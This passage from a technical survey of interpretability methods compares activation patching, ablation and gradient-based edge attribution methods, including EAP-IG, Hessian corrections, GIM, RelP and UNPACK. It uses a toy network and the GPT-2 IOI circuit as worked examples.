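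The IOI circuit may still contain both kinds of component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 10.2 had almost no effect in the intact model (0.05) but a clear one after they removed the name movers (0.31), much like R. Head 11.2 went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, which looks more like a head that had been opposing the name movers. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers did not respond at all. This doesn't quite fit the usual description of all eight as backups, although Gong and colleagues' totals are for direct contributions and these figures include indirect effects.

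Gong and colleagues address this by scoring each component twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of components removed, and ranking components by how much their effect grows. When they removed the name movers, this method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Testing the 141 remaining heads is feasible, since it takes 284 evaluations on each input. The method also requires the researcher to know in advance which components to remove, which is harder. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method was also much less accurate outside the name mover example. Across 12 tests on four kinds of component, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair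 that each component carried.

### Effects that cancel

Effects can cancel within a single prompt as well as in an average over many. In the network with R, corrupting C lowers the output by 3 points through C's direct edge and raises it by 2 through R, so C scores only −1. If R's formula had a 3 instead of a 2, C would score zero despite its two strong connections.

In GPT-2 small, restoring head 9.9, a name mover, in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29. The negative name movers probably account for part of the gap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them, 10.7, switched from hurting the right answer to helping it when they removed the name movers.

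The effects of whole groups of heads can also cancel. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the right answer when the circuit was intact, since corrupting them lowered the logit difference by 1.44. But corrupting them when the circuit was already corrupted raised it by 1.08, so no single score for these heads could describe both situations.

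Edge patching can separate routes whose effects cancel within one component's score, but in GPT-2 small it takes about 200 times as many runs as patching components. Detecting cancellation between components requires intervening on several at once. Accounting for every interaction with certainty would require testing every combination, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Wang and colleagues made their search feasible by sorting heads into groups with similar roles, which required already having a good idea of the mechanism.

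### Values outside the normal range

An intervention can also put a component into a state that it would never reach by itself, and the score then partly reflects how the network handles that state. Ahmad and colleagues put replacement values on a common scale, which they call the dose:

dose = (replacement value − midpoint) ÷ half the gap between the clean and corrupted values

The clean value always has dose +1 and the corrupted value −1. In the original toy network, A is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so replacing it with zero gives a dose of −1. If the clean input is instead x = 5 and the corrupted input x = 4, A is 10 and 8 respectively, and zero has a dose of −9. Giving A its corrupted value lowers y from 32 to 26, while zeroing it lowers y to 5, a fall of 27 that is almost four times the difference in y between the two inputs.

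Mean ablation has the same problem in a milder form. The mean may be close to the midpoint between two inputs' activations on average, but when those activations are very similar, even a small distance from the midpoint is large compared with the difference between them. Conmy and colleagues report an argument that replacing activations with either zeros or means takes a model too far from activations that could actually occur.

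Layer normalisation makes zeroing even riskier. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M, a small language model, had its largest direct effects. Zeroing the head always shrank the residual stream, while replacing its output with its output on other text did so 91% of the time. For a head in the last layer, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

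Researchers have not settled on one replacement value (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*; Zhang and Nanda, 2024, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*). A value from a matched corrupted prompt is usually the most realistic, but this method requires building matched prompts, and the score reflects only what differs between the prompts in each pair.

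Even then, the combination of values may be impossible. In the toy network, A is always twice B, so no input gives A = 0 and B = 1, but patching A creates that state. An optimised constant, which Li and Janson call optimal ablation, requires a separate optimisation for each component. Another option is to repeat the experiment with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and mean ablation as a check.

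### Directions the network does not use

Researchers can also patch one direction within a component's activation and leave the rest unchanged. This is useful when the nodes are features, but it can create an effect that the component itself doesn't have.

Patching one direction of a component's output can change the metric even when patching the whole output does not. Suppose a component outputs (1, 0) on the clean input and (0, 0) on the corrupted input, and later components read only the second number. Patching the whole output changes nothing that they read, so the component correctly scores zero. Suppose instead that the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, in which both numbers change equally. The corrupted output minus the clean output is (−1, 0), and the projection of this difference onto the diagonal is (−½, −½). Adding that projection to the clean output gives (½, −½).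 The second number was 0 on both inputs but is now −½, so the metric may change.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, notes that such an illusion can pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity. Ahmad and colleagues add that other researchers dispute that patches work in this way. Patching the whole component too is a sensible check that takes one extra run. It exposes the problem in the example above, but the comparison is harder to interpret if the component also has a real effect.

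### Sufficient to patch, unnecessary to keep

A patch can also disagree with an ablation when effects simply add and nothing compensates. Khemais proves this for an idealised network whose output is a fixed part plus contributions from several components. A positive output selects one answer and a negative output the other. Let aᵢ be the contribution of component i. Its effects on the output for input 2 are:

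change from patching in its value from input 1 = aᵢ(input 1) − aᵢ(input 2)

change from ablating it = −aᵢ(input 2)

Patching depends on the difference between the two inputs, while ablation depends only on the component's level on input 2. Neither quantity limits the other. Suppose the fixed part is 0.5, and each of two components contributes 0.75 on input 1 and −0.75 on input 2:

| Intervention | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 |
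|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Patch either component from input 1 into input 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ablate either component | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Ablate both components | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either patch is sufficient to flip the answer on input 2, but neither component is necessary for the original answer. Khemais gives a similar construction for any number of components, two or more. A researcher who ran only ablations might conclude that no component matters, while each component would seem to control the answer to someone who ran only patches.

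The gap in this example comes entirely from the replacement value, since patching moves a component from −0.75 to 0.75 and ablation moves it only to zero. Khemais describes the contrast as changing activations versus editing weights, but also proves that the two methods give identical results when they remove the same part of a single component. Researchers should therefore report the replacement value with every score and not treat a failed ablation as a failed patch.

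The last row of the table shows what Khemais calls conditional collapse. The network can no longer distinguish the two inputs and gives the first answer to both, so it always gets input 2 wrong. Both outputs equal the average of their original values, here (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, when the removed contributions average zero over the two inputs and nothing left in the network distinguishes the inputs.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that look up a key in a short list. A marker indicates whether the prompt shows the key itself or a stand-in that the model must first translate. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating that block left 57% of answers correct. The theory predicts this disagreement between patching and ablation, and here it occurred in a trained model, though a tiny one with an artificial task.

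Joint ablation, the natural remedy, gave less clear results. In another network, ablating one attention head made the model translate keys that needed no translation in 93% of the cases tested. Ablating the same head together with an MLP block had the opposite effect: the model left the stand-ins untranslated 98% of the time and handled ordinary keys almost perfectly. The idealised theory rules out such a reversal when both ablations meet its conditions, so at least one ablation did not meet them. Khemais found that the conditions held closely enough to guarantee a collapse in only 10% of the cases measured.

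## How can gradients estimate the score of every edge at once?

Edge patching needs a separate run for every edge. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed estimating the scores from the slope of the metric instead, which takes about as much computation as four forward passes, however many edges the model has. The estimate can be far from the exact score, though, and most later work on it tries to predict or reduce the error.

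### A first-order estimate of edge patching

The gradient of a metric is the list of its slopes with respect to the numbers it depends on. When those numbers change slightly, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in the metric by multiplying each slope by the change in its number and adding up the results.

For an edge from u to v, let Δ be the corrupted output of u minus its clean output, and let g be the gradient of the metric at v's input on the clean run. Edge patching changes v's input by exactly Δ. The expansion is then

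metric with u→v patched = clean metric + g · Δ + higher-order terms

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Subtracting the clean metric and dropping the higher-order terms leaves an estimate of the exact edge score:

EAP score of u→v = g · Δ

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used this formula to rank all the edges in a model and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP).

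The gradient at v's input covers only the routes from u to the metric that pass through v. The gradient at u's output covers every route and gives the attribution patching score of u as a whole component. Because u's output enters each later input as one term in a sum, the EAP scores of all the edges leaving u add up to u's component score. Exact patching scores do not generally add up this way.

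### Why two forward passes and one backward pass are enough

One forward pass on the corrupted input and one on the clean input give Δ for every component. A backward pass on the clean run gives the gradients. It starts at the metric and works back towards the input, using the gradients it has already computed to get the next ones. By the time it reaches the input, it has computed the gradient at every point where a component reads from the residual stream. Training uses the same procedure to find how each weight affects the model's error, but here the researcher keeps the gradients for the activations.

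In GPT-2 small, edges start at 157 nodes (the embedding, the heads and the MLP blocks) and end at 445 inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the logits). The three passes give one change for each node and one gradient for each input at every token position. Each of the 32,491 edge scores combines the change for the node where the edge starts with the gradient for the input where it ends, so no edge needs a separate run.

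A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to four. Nanda estimated that, on a 100-token prompt, using gradients to score every head at every position in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of the model, would be 30,000 times faster than activation patching. The same arithmetic gives a speed-up of about 8,000 times for the edges of GPT-2 small.

Nanda presented the method as a way to find candidates and recommended checking the highest scores with real patches. When the method is used this way, false negatives do more harm than false positives, because these checks will expose an inflated score, but a researcher may never check an edge that wrongly scores near zero.

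### How close the estimates come

On the toy network's clean input, A is 2 and C is 1. C falls by 1 for every unit that A falls, and y falls by 3 for every unit that C falls, so the gradient at C's input is 3. Corrupting A changes it by −2, so the EAP score of A→C is −2 × 3 = −6. This is twice the exact score of −3, because extrapolating the gradient linearly takes C down to −1, whereas ReLU stops it at 0 once A has fallen to 1.

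Nanda's original version takes the gradient on the corrupted run, where it estimates the effect of restoring a clean value. At x = 0, C is off and a small change in A has no effect on it, so the gradient is 0 and the strong connection from A to C disappears. In the table below, every column scores the change from the clean value to the corrupted value. The last column uses the average gradient as x moves between the two inputs:

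| Edge | Edge patching | Clean gradient | Corrupted gradient | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | −3 | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| B→C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A→output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B→output | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C→output | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The gradient estimates are exact for the edges into the output, because y is a weighted sum of C and B. Only the edge that passes through ReLU can have an inexact estimate.

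In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with scores from exact edge patching on a small model that completes the documentation of a Python function. The agreement was fairly weak. A straight line fitted to the two sets of scores had a slope of 0.531 and an R² of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the exact scores. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

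However, the slope is weak evidence for a general factor of two. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and an ordinary least-squares line between two equally spread sets of scores has a slope equal to their correlation. The numbers are therefore consistent with estimates that are about the right size overall but often wrong for individual edges. Syed and colleagues did find a real overestimate for the outlying edges. When they gradually moved the value on each of these edges from clean to corrupted, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, much as y does when A falls.

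Accuracy also depends on how much is replaced. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. This favours edge scores because each edge carries the output of only one component.

### Saturation and the average gradient

The zero in the corrupted column is a case of saturation, where the metric is flat at the point where the researcher takes the gradient but not everywhere between the clean and corrupted values. Saturation can also happen on the clean input. For instance, if C levelled off above A = 1.5, the clean gradient would be zero even though corrupting A would still lower y.

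Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older method for scoring the words in an input. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs in m steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

EAP-IG score of u→v = Δ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) ÷ m

Here gₖ is the gradient at v's input when the blend is k/m clean. In the toy network, the gradient at C's input is 3 when x is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. The average is 1.5, and −2 × 1.5 gives the exact score of −3. The result is less precise with few steps. Hanna and colleagues use five. In the toy network, three of those five blends put x above 0.5, so the average gradient is 1.8 and the score is −3.6.

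EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, for which plain EAP fails. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing is patched, so the clean run is a minimum where every gradient is zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using gradients at the blended inputs, which are nonzero. However, Wu, Tonin and Cevher report numerical problems with this metric in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). EAP-GP (2025) also aims to reduce saturation, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists it among the scoring rules that lead to more faithful circuits.

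Averaging the gradient does not always bring the estimate closer to edge patching, because blending the inputs changes every component at once. Suppose y = p × q, and both p and q fall steadily from 1 on the clean input to 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting p alone lowers y by 1, and the estimate from the clean gradient is exactly −1. Along the blended path, q falls together with p, so the average gradient at p is only 0.5 and EAP-IG gives each input a score of −0.5. These scores add up to the total effect, but they reflect an intervention that changes both inputs together, while edge patching changes only one.

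A researcher could get an edge's exact score by changing its value over enough steps, keeping everything else clean, and averaging the gradients. That would take several backward passes per edge, while patching the edge directly takes one forward pass.

### Weighting each gradient by how far the activation moved

EAP-IG gives every step along the path the same weight, although u's output may change much more in some steps than in others. Wu and colleagues replace the plain average with conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in u's output during that step:

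conductance of u→v = sum over all steps of (gradient at v's input · change in u's output during the step)

They call the resulting method conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. It needs the same number of passes as EAP-IG.

The two scores agree on A→C because A changes at a constant rate as x does. They differ when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose C feeds another component, D = ReLU(C − 0.5), and y = 3C + B + D. On the clean input, D is 0.5, so patching C→D lowers y by 0.5. The gradient at D's input is 1 only when C is above 0.5, in the last quarter of the path from x = 0 to x = 1, so EAP-IG gives −1 × 0.25 = −0.25. But half of the change in C occurs in that quarter, so conductance gives the correct score, −0.5.

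If another edge with a linear effect had an exact score of −0.4, EAP-IG would rank it above C→D even though C→D matters more. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance avoids this kind of mistake for any function that is a sum of separate branches, each depending on its own activation. In such a function, one branch has a larger absolute conductance than another if and only if patching it changes the output more. They call this property additive order preservation and show that integrated gradients lacks it.

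Within one branch, adding up slope times change over small enough steps gives the full change in the branch's contribution that patching it would produce. This is guaranteed only for the full path, so a calculation with only a few steps can still put the scores in the wrong order.

The theorem also requires that the branches do not interact. With y = p × q, conductance still gives −0.5 for each input, while patching either one gives −1. Wu and colleagues argue that sums of branches are a reasonable model because the residual stream is a sum, and because a first-order expansion of any function has this form. In a transformer, however, later components apply nonlinear functions to that sum, which creates interactions between components. Wu and colleagues also report that when they resample the data, CEAP's circuits vary no more than EAP-IG's, and sometimes less.

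### Errors that come from the rest of the network

Instead of averaging gradients, a researcher can try to calculate the term that EAP drops. Zhang and Wang did this for component scores. They write the error of attribution patching as

exact effect − estimate = ½ Δᵀ H Δ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, which are the rates at which the metric's slopes change as the activation changes. The first term measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size, so the first term usually dominates when the patch is small.

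H describes everything between the patched activation and the metric. Zhang and Wang found that the local curvature, meaning that of the patched neuron's own activation function, predicts almost nothing, though it is much easier to use. In three models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. A correction based on local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction. They explain that most later operations are close to linear and pass on little of the neuron's own curvature, while interactions across later layers add curvature that a local calculation leaves out.

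They compute the full term without writing out H. The researcher takes the gradient g, multiplies it by Δ to get one number, and then takes the gradient of that number. The result is H multiplied by Δ, known as a Hessian-vector product. The corrected estimate is

g · Δ + ½ Δ · (HΔ)

Suppose the metric is a² and a falls from 1 to 0. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate of the change in the metric is −2. The second derivative is also 2, which adds ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1 and brings the estimate to −1, the exact change.

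On the toy network this correction adds nothing. ReLU consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, and the score of A→C stays at −6. The mathematical guarantee assumes a smooth curve along the whole path of the patch, and the kink violates that assumption. The correction can work in GPT-2 and most other language models because they use smooth activation functions.

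When the patch is large, one correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and the curvature at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact scores:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
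|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 small, end year of a war | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 tested combinations of model and task, by about 4% to 92%. It greatly increased the error for Pythia-410M on IOI, where the patches were too large for a single step. Estimates for factual completion remained inaccurate in every model, even with five steps. The corrupted prompts for this task replaced one token with a random one, which may change the activations more than swapping two names does.

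A large error in the scores does not always ruin the ranking. Zhang and Wang report rank correlations between attribution patching and exact patching ranging from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B's factual completion task. On that Gemma task, the scores of the top five components were off by half of the full range. The correction had little effect on the overall rankings and helped most near the cut-off where researchers decide which heads to keep.

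In GPT-2 small, the five-step correction raised the overlap with the exact top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2% on the task of predicting the end year of a war. On IOI, attribution patching already recovered 95% of the top 20 heads, and the correction recovered all of them. Head 4.11, a previous token head in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

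Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score is

|Δ · (HΔ)| ÷ (2 × |g · Δ|)

This is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A score near zero suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Head 4.11 had a score of 1.32. For the heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged were fine. The toy edge A→C would get a score of zero even though its estimate is wrong.

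The main drawback is the amount of computation. The curvature term needs a separate calculation for each component, because one joint calculation would mix in the interactions between components. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head on each prompt for the one-step correction. Patching the head exactly takes one forward pass, so a researcher with enough compute to correct every head could apparently patch them all instead. The reliability score takes as much computation as the one-step correction because it uses the same curvature term.

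### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Other methods keep the single backward pass but change how it treats certain operations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that lead attribution patching to miss important components. Zhang and Wang summarise them as cancellation and a mismatch between activation regions. The toy network with the corrupted gradient shows the mismatch, since C is off where the researcher takes the gradient but on at the other end of the patch. Cancellation occurs when a component's effects along two routes nearly offset each other, so that small errors in either slope determine the result.

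Their method, AtP\*, changes the calculation in two ways. It recomputes a head's attention weights when it estimates the effect of changing a query or key, instead of approximating them from the slope. It also repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that opposing effects along different routes are less likely to cancel. Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching did better than the other fast approximations they tested, and that AtP\* did better still. They also give a way to bound the probability that AtP\* has missed something important.

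Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) focus on interactions between components in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), uses EAP's formula with three changes to the gradients.

The most distinctive change concerns softmax, the function that turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same value. If a researcher removes one of the two attention scores, softmax moves its weight to the other position, and the head's output stays the same. The gradient misses both scores for the same reason. For the attention score at position j it is

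weight of j × sum over other positions k of (weight of k × (gⱼ − gₖ))

where gⱼ is the slope of the metric with respect to the attention weight at j. When the positions that receive most of the attention have equal slopes, the differences between them are zero and almost nothing is left. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and found it in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

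During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention weights using softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. Positions whose values differ from those of the most attended positions then get more weight, so the gradient doesn't vanish. For example, with attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on the values 1, 1 and 0, the gradient with respect to the first attention score is about 0.01, and GIM's temperature of 2 at least doubles it.

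GIM also holds the scale factor in layer normalisation constant, so that self-repair through rescaling no longer hides part of a component's influence.

The last change corrects double counting where the network multiplies two values that depend on the same source. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 gives a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, so the attention score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180. The gradient estimate of this drop is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the full product once through the query and once through the key. GIM divides the gradient by 2 at such multiplications, which gives the correct value of 180 here.

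Halving can also introduce an error. If an edge carries the input only to the query and the key stays at 15, the ordinary gradient gives the exact value, 3 × 4 × 15 = 180, and halving it gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse when a component contributes more to one side than to the other, and that they assumed, somewhat naively, that a change upstream always affects all the interacting attention scores.

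These changes make GIM estimate what happens when several connections change together. It should therefore estimate the effects of single patches poorly, and Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But it was better than EAP-IG at finding circuits on most tasks in the MIB benchmark, which tests many edges at once. Whether to use it depends on whether a researcher wants to know about one connection or a group.

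RelP, short for relevance patching, goes further and replaces the nonlinear operations in the backward pass with linear ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe the rules they used on Llama 3.1 8B:

- Normalisation divides by a constant, fixed at its value on the current input.
- SiLU, the model's activation function, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP holds that factor constant.
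- The attention weights stay fixed, so gradients pass only through the values that a head carries over.
- Where the network multiplies two values, the gradient is divided by 2, as in GIM.

The forward pass doesn't change, and the score is still Δ times the gradient. Under these rules, the total credited to the components stays the same from layer to layer. On the toy network, RelP would still give −6, because ReLU's factor is 1 on the clean input and holding it constant doesn't change the slope.

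Fixing the attention weights affects edges more seriously, because a component that acts only by changing where a later head attends gets no credit. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers in just this way, through the name movers' queries, so these rules would give those edges a score of zero.

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on neurons, using prompts in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and RelP usually did better than integrated gradients while using one backward pass instead of ten. This is good evidence that RelP finds neurons that matter for the task, but a method can select the right neurons and still get the size of their effects wrong, so the result doesn't show that RelP's scores match exact patching.

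### Correcting the estimates with a few exact measurements

An exact measurement of one component shows both its true effect and the error of its estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use this in a method called Guided-AP. It relies on their finding that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. For each layer, the method works as follows:

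1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates into eight equal groups, and draw a small random sample from each group.
3. Patch the sampled components exactly and find the median error.
4. Add this median to the estimate of every component that has not been patched.
5. Use the rest of the measurements on the components with the largest estimates, and replace those estimates with the exact values.

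Guided-AP made 256 exact measurements in each layer. Each layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 MLP neurons. The comparison method used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates unchanged. Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on choosing the right verb form. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the reductions were between 14% and 18%.

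The sample needs to be random. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error on IOI nearly doubled, because those neurons are not typical. The median also doesn't correct an isolated error. In the toy network, A's component score is off by 3 while the scores of B and C are exact, so the median error is zero. Only the last step would correct A's score, since A has the largest estimate.

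The correction mostly improves the accuracy of the many small scores. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so a researcher who wants only the most important components would gain little from it. The correction can still save time when every score must be accurate. To bring the total error on IOI below 1% of the total effect, patching only the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. But for verb forms, 32 exact measurements without correction reached the same target in 0.4 seconds.

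Measurements on earlier prompts can also improve the scores. A component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so Zhang and colleagues took exact measurements of some attention heads on a set of calibration prompts and used each head's average error to correct its average score on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average scores by 75% to 79% in two models, without exact measurements on the new prompts. They estimate that, where calibration helps, it saves more computation than it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

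On IOI, the same correction increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. This probably happened because the calibration measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts were not typical of its errors on others. Zhang and colleagues tested only components, and errors on edges may follow different patterns. The within-prompt version is the easiest to apply to edges, since a researcher can patch a random sample of them exactly and check whether the estimates' errors share a sign before correcting the rest.

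## How are connections scored by tracing contributions along paths?

Patching and its gradient estimates compare two inputs, so they need a corrupted prompt, and many texts don't have an obvious one. To learn why a model continued a news article with a particular word, a researcher would first have to write a matching article that leads to a different word. Contribution methods need only the original run. They divide a value the network computed, such as a logit, among the components that produced it.

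### Contribution and effect

On the toy network's clean input, y is 4, of which 3 comes from C and 1 from B. C is on, so it equals A − 1 = 2 − 1. C's 3 therefore splits into 3 × 2 = 6 from A and 3 × (−1) = −3 from C's bias, the constant −1 in its formula:

y = 6 (A, through C) − 3 (C's bias) + 1 (B) = 4

But corrupting A lowers y by only 3, because C stops at 0. The contribution of 6 correctly describes how the 4 came about but poorly predicts what would happen without A.

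The EAP score of A→C was −6, which matches the contribution in size partly by luck. Both calculations use the same slope of 3, but EAP multiplies it by the change in A between the two inputs, while a contribution multiplies it by A itself. The results have the same size only because A is 0 on the corrupted input. On the earlier pair of inputs, x = 5 and x = 4, A contributes 3 × 10 = 30 to y, but corrupting it lowers y by only 6 because most of its contribution is the same on both inputs. In the extreme case, C's bias contributes −3 whenever C is on, but patching it does nothing because its value never changes.

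### Information Flow Routes

In a transformer the components add vectors to the residual stream, so a contribution method also needs a rule for turning each vector's share of a sum into one number. Information Flow Routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, scores each vector by how close it is to the total:

score of a term = size of total − size of (term − total), or 0 if this is negative

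The rule measures a vector's size by summing the absolute values of its entries. The method starts at the model's final state and applies the rule backwards through the residual stream. In the toy sum 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, where A contributes 6, the bias −3 and B 1, A scores only 2 because its contribution overshoots the total. The bias scores 0 because it points the other way, and B scores 1. A graph of these scores can show where information came from, but not which components worked against the answer.

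The scores also don't depend on which answer the researcher asks about. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, ran Information Flow Routes on prompts with three different names. The third name received 7.2% of the credit whether or not it was the target. This limitation matters less for finding the important words in a text. Chen and colleagues removed tokens from ordinary sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model lost its prediction. Information Flow Routes did almost exactly as well as their own method.

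### Passing credit backwards with UNPACK

That method, UNPACK, gives signed credit for a chosen answer. It relies on a similarity between the two kinds of transformer component. An attention head uses its attention weights to select values from token positions, and an MLP block uses its neurons' activations to select from a fixed set of output vectors. UNPACK keeps these weights and activations as they were in the run and traces credit backwards:

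1. Give each component a credit equal to its direct contribution to the target logit, or to the logit difference.
2. Divide a component's credit among the items it selected, which are token positions for a head and neurons for an MLP block. An item that pushed in the direction of the target gets positive credit, and one that pushed against it gets negative credit. After the first step, the component's own layer output replaces the target as the reference direction.
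3. Divide each item's share among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, these are the terms of the sum that it read. For a head, a third of the share goes to each of the query, key and value inputs, and UNPACK divides each third among the components that wrote that input.
4. Repeat for each component that received credit, until all of it reaches the token embeddings.

On the toy network, C starts with a credit of 3 and B with 1. UNPACK leaves biases out, so A is the only source of C's input and gets the full 3 instead of 6. The total is still 4. A's contribution on the same network and input thus depends on how the method accounts for a constant. A's credit of 3 matches the size of its effect here, but only by coincidence. At x = 5, UNPACK would give A a credit of 27, while replacing A with its value at x = 4 would still lower y by 6.

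The equal split between query, key and value is also a convention, since nothing in the model determines that each should get a third. It has a practical advantage over RelP's rules because it still gives credit to a component that only changes where a head attends.

Credit can also grow very large when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Suppose a component with a credit of 1 reads two terms, 10 and −9. Dividing each by their sum would pass on credits of 10 and −9, and repeated steps like this would make the credits enormous. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute values, which is 15.2 here, so it passes on 0.66 and −0.59. The credits then no longer add up to the component's own credit. In a small test on 15 prompts, UNPACK ranked input tokens no better than chance without this floor, and the ranking was reliable with every floor of 20% or more.

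### UNPACK on the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues had used path patching to establish which heads feed which in the IOI circuit, and through which input. Chen and colleagues checked whether UNPACK could find the same connections without any corrupted prompts. They started the trace at the receiving heads instead of the logits, and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received through each input:

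| Receiving input | Source | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover queries | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 100% of traces |
| S-inhibition values | Duplicate token heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition values | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction keys | Previous token heads | 3 | 98% |
| Name mover keys | S-inhibition heads | 10 | 48% |

The first four rows are connections in the circuit, and all rank near the top. The last row is a connection outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues never patched the name movers' keys, so UNPACK's low ranking of this connection adds some evidence that they were right to leave it out.

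These rankings exclude the heads in layer 0. With those heads included, the S-inhibition heads fall to third place in the name movers' queries, and the previous token heads fall to seventh in the induction heads' keys. To find out why layer 0 ranks so high, Chen and colleagues repeated the traces on control prompts in which no name occurs twice. In traces from the S-inhibition heads, duplicate token head 3.0's share of the credit fell from 4.39% to 0.21%, and induction head 5.5's share fell from 3.01% to 0.25%. Head 0.11's share was 13.86% on the task prompts and 14.40% on the control prompts.

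Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias term, which contributes to every prompt whether or not the task is present. C's bias does the same on a small scale. But head 1.8, which is not in the IOI circuit, also received more credit than any circuit head above layer 0 in the same traces, and its share rose from 6.15% to 7.71% in prompts without the repeated name. Ignoring layer 0 is therefore not enough to separate the task from the background. Separating them required a matched control prompt, which contribution methods are supposed to make unnecessary.

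Chen and colleagues had no such control for the task of predicting the end year of a war, so those results are harder to interpret. An earlier study of GPT-2 small had found that MLP block 8 relies on six particular heads. UNPACK's highest-ranked head among these six came second out of 60 components when layer 0 was excluded, but tenth out of 74 when it was included. If six components were drawn at random from the 74, the highest-ranked would come about eleventh on average, so the full ranking provides almost no evidence of this connection.

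### UNPACK's connection strengths and ablation

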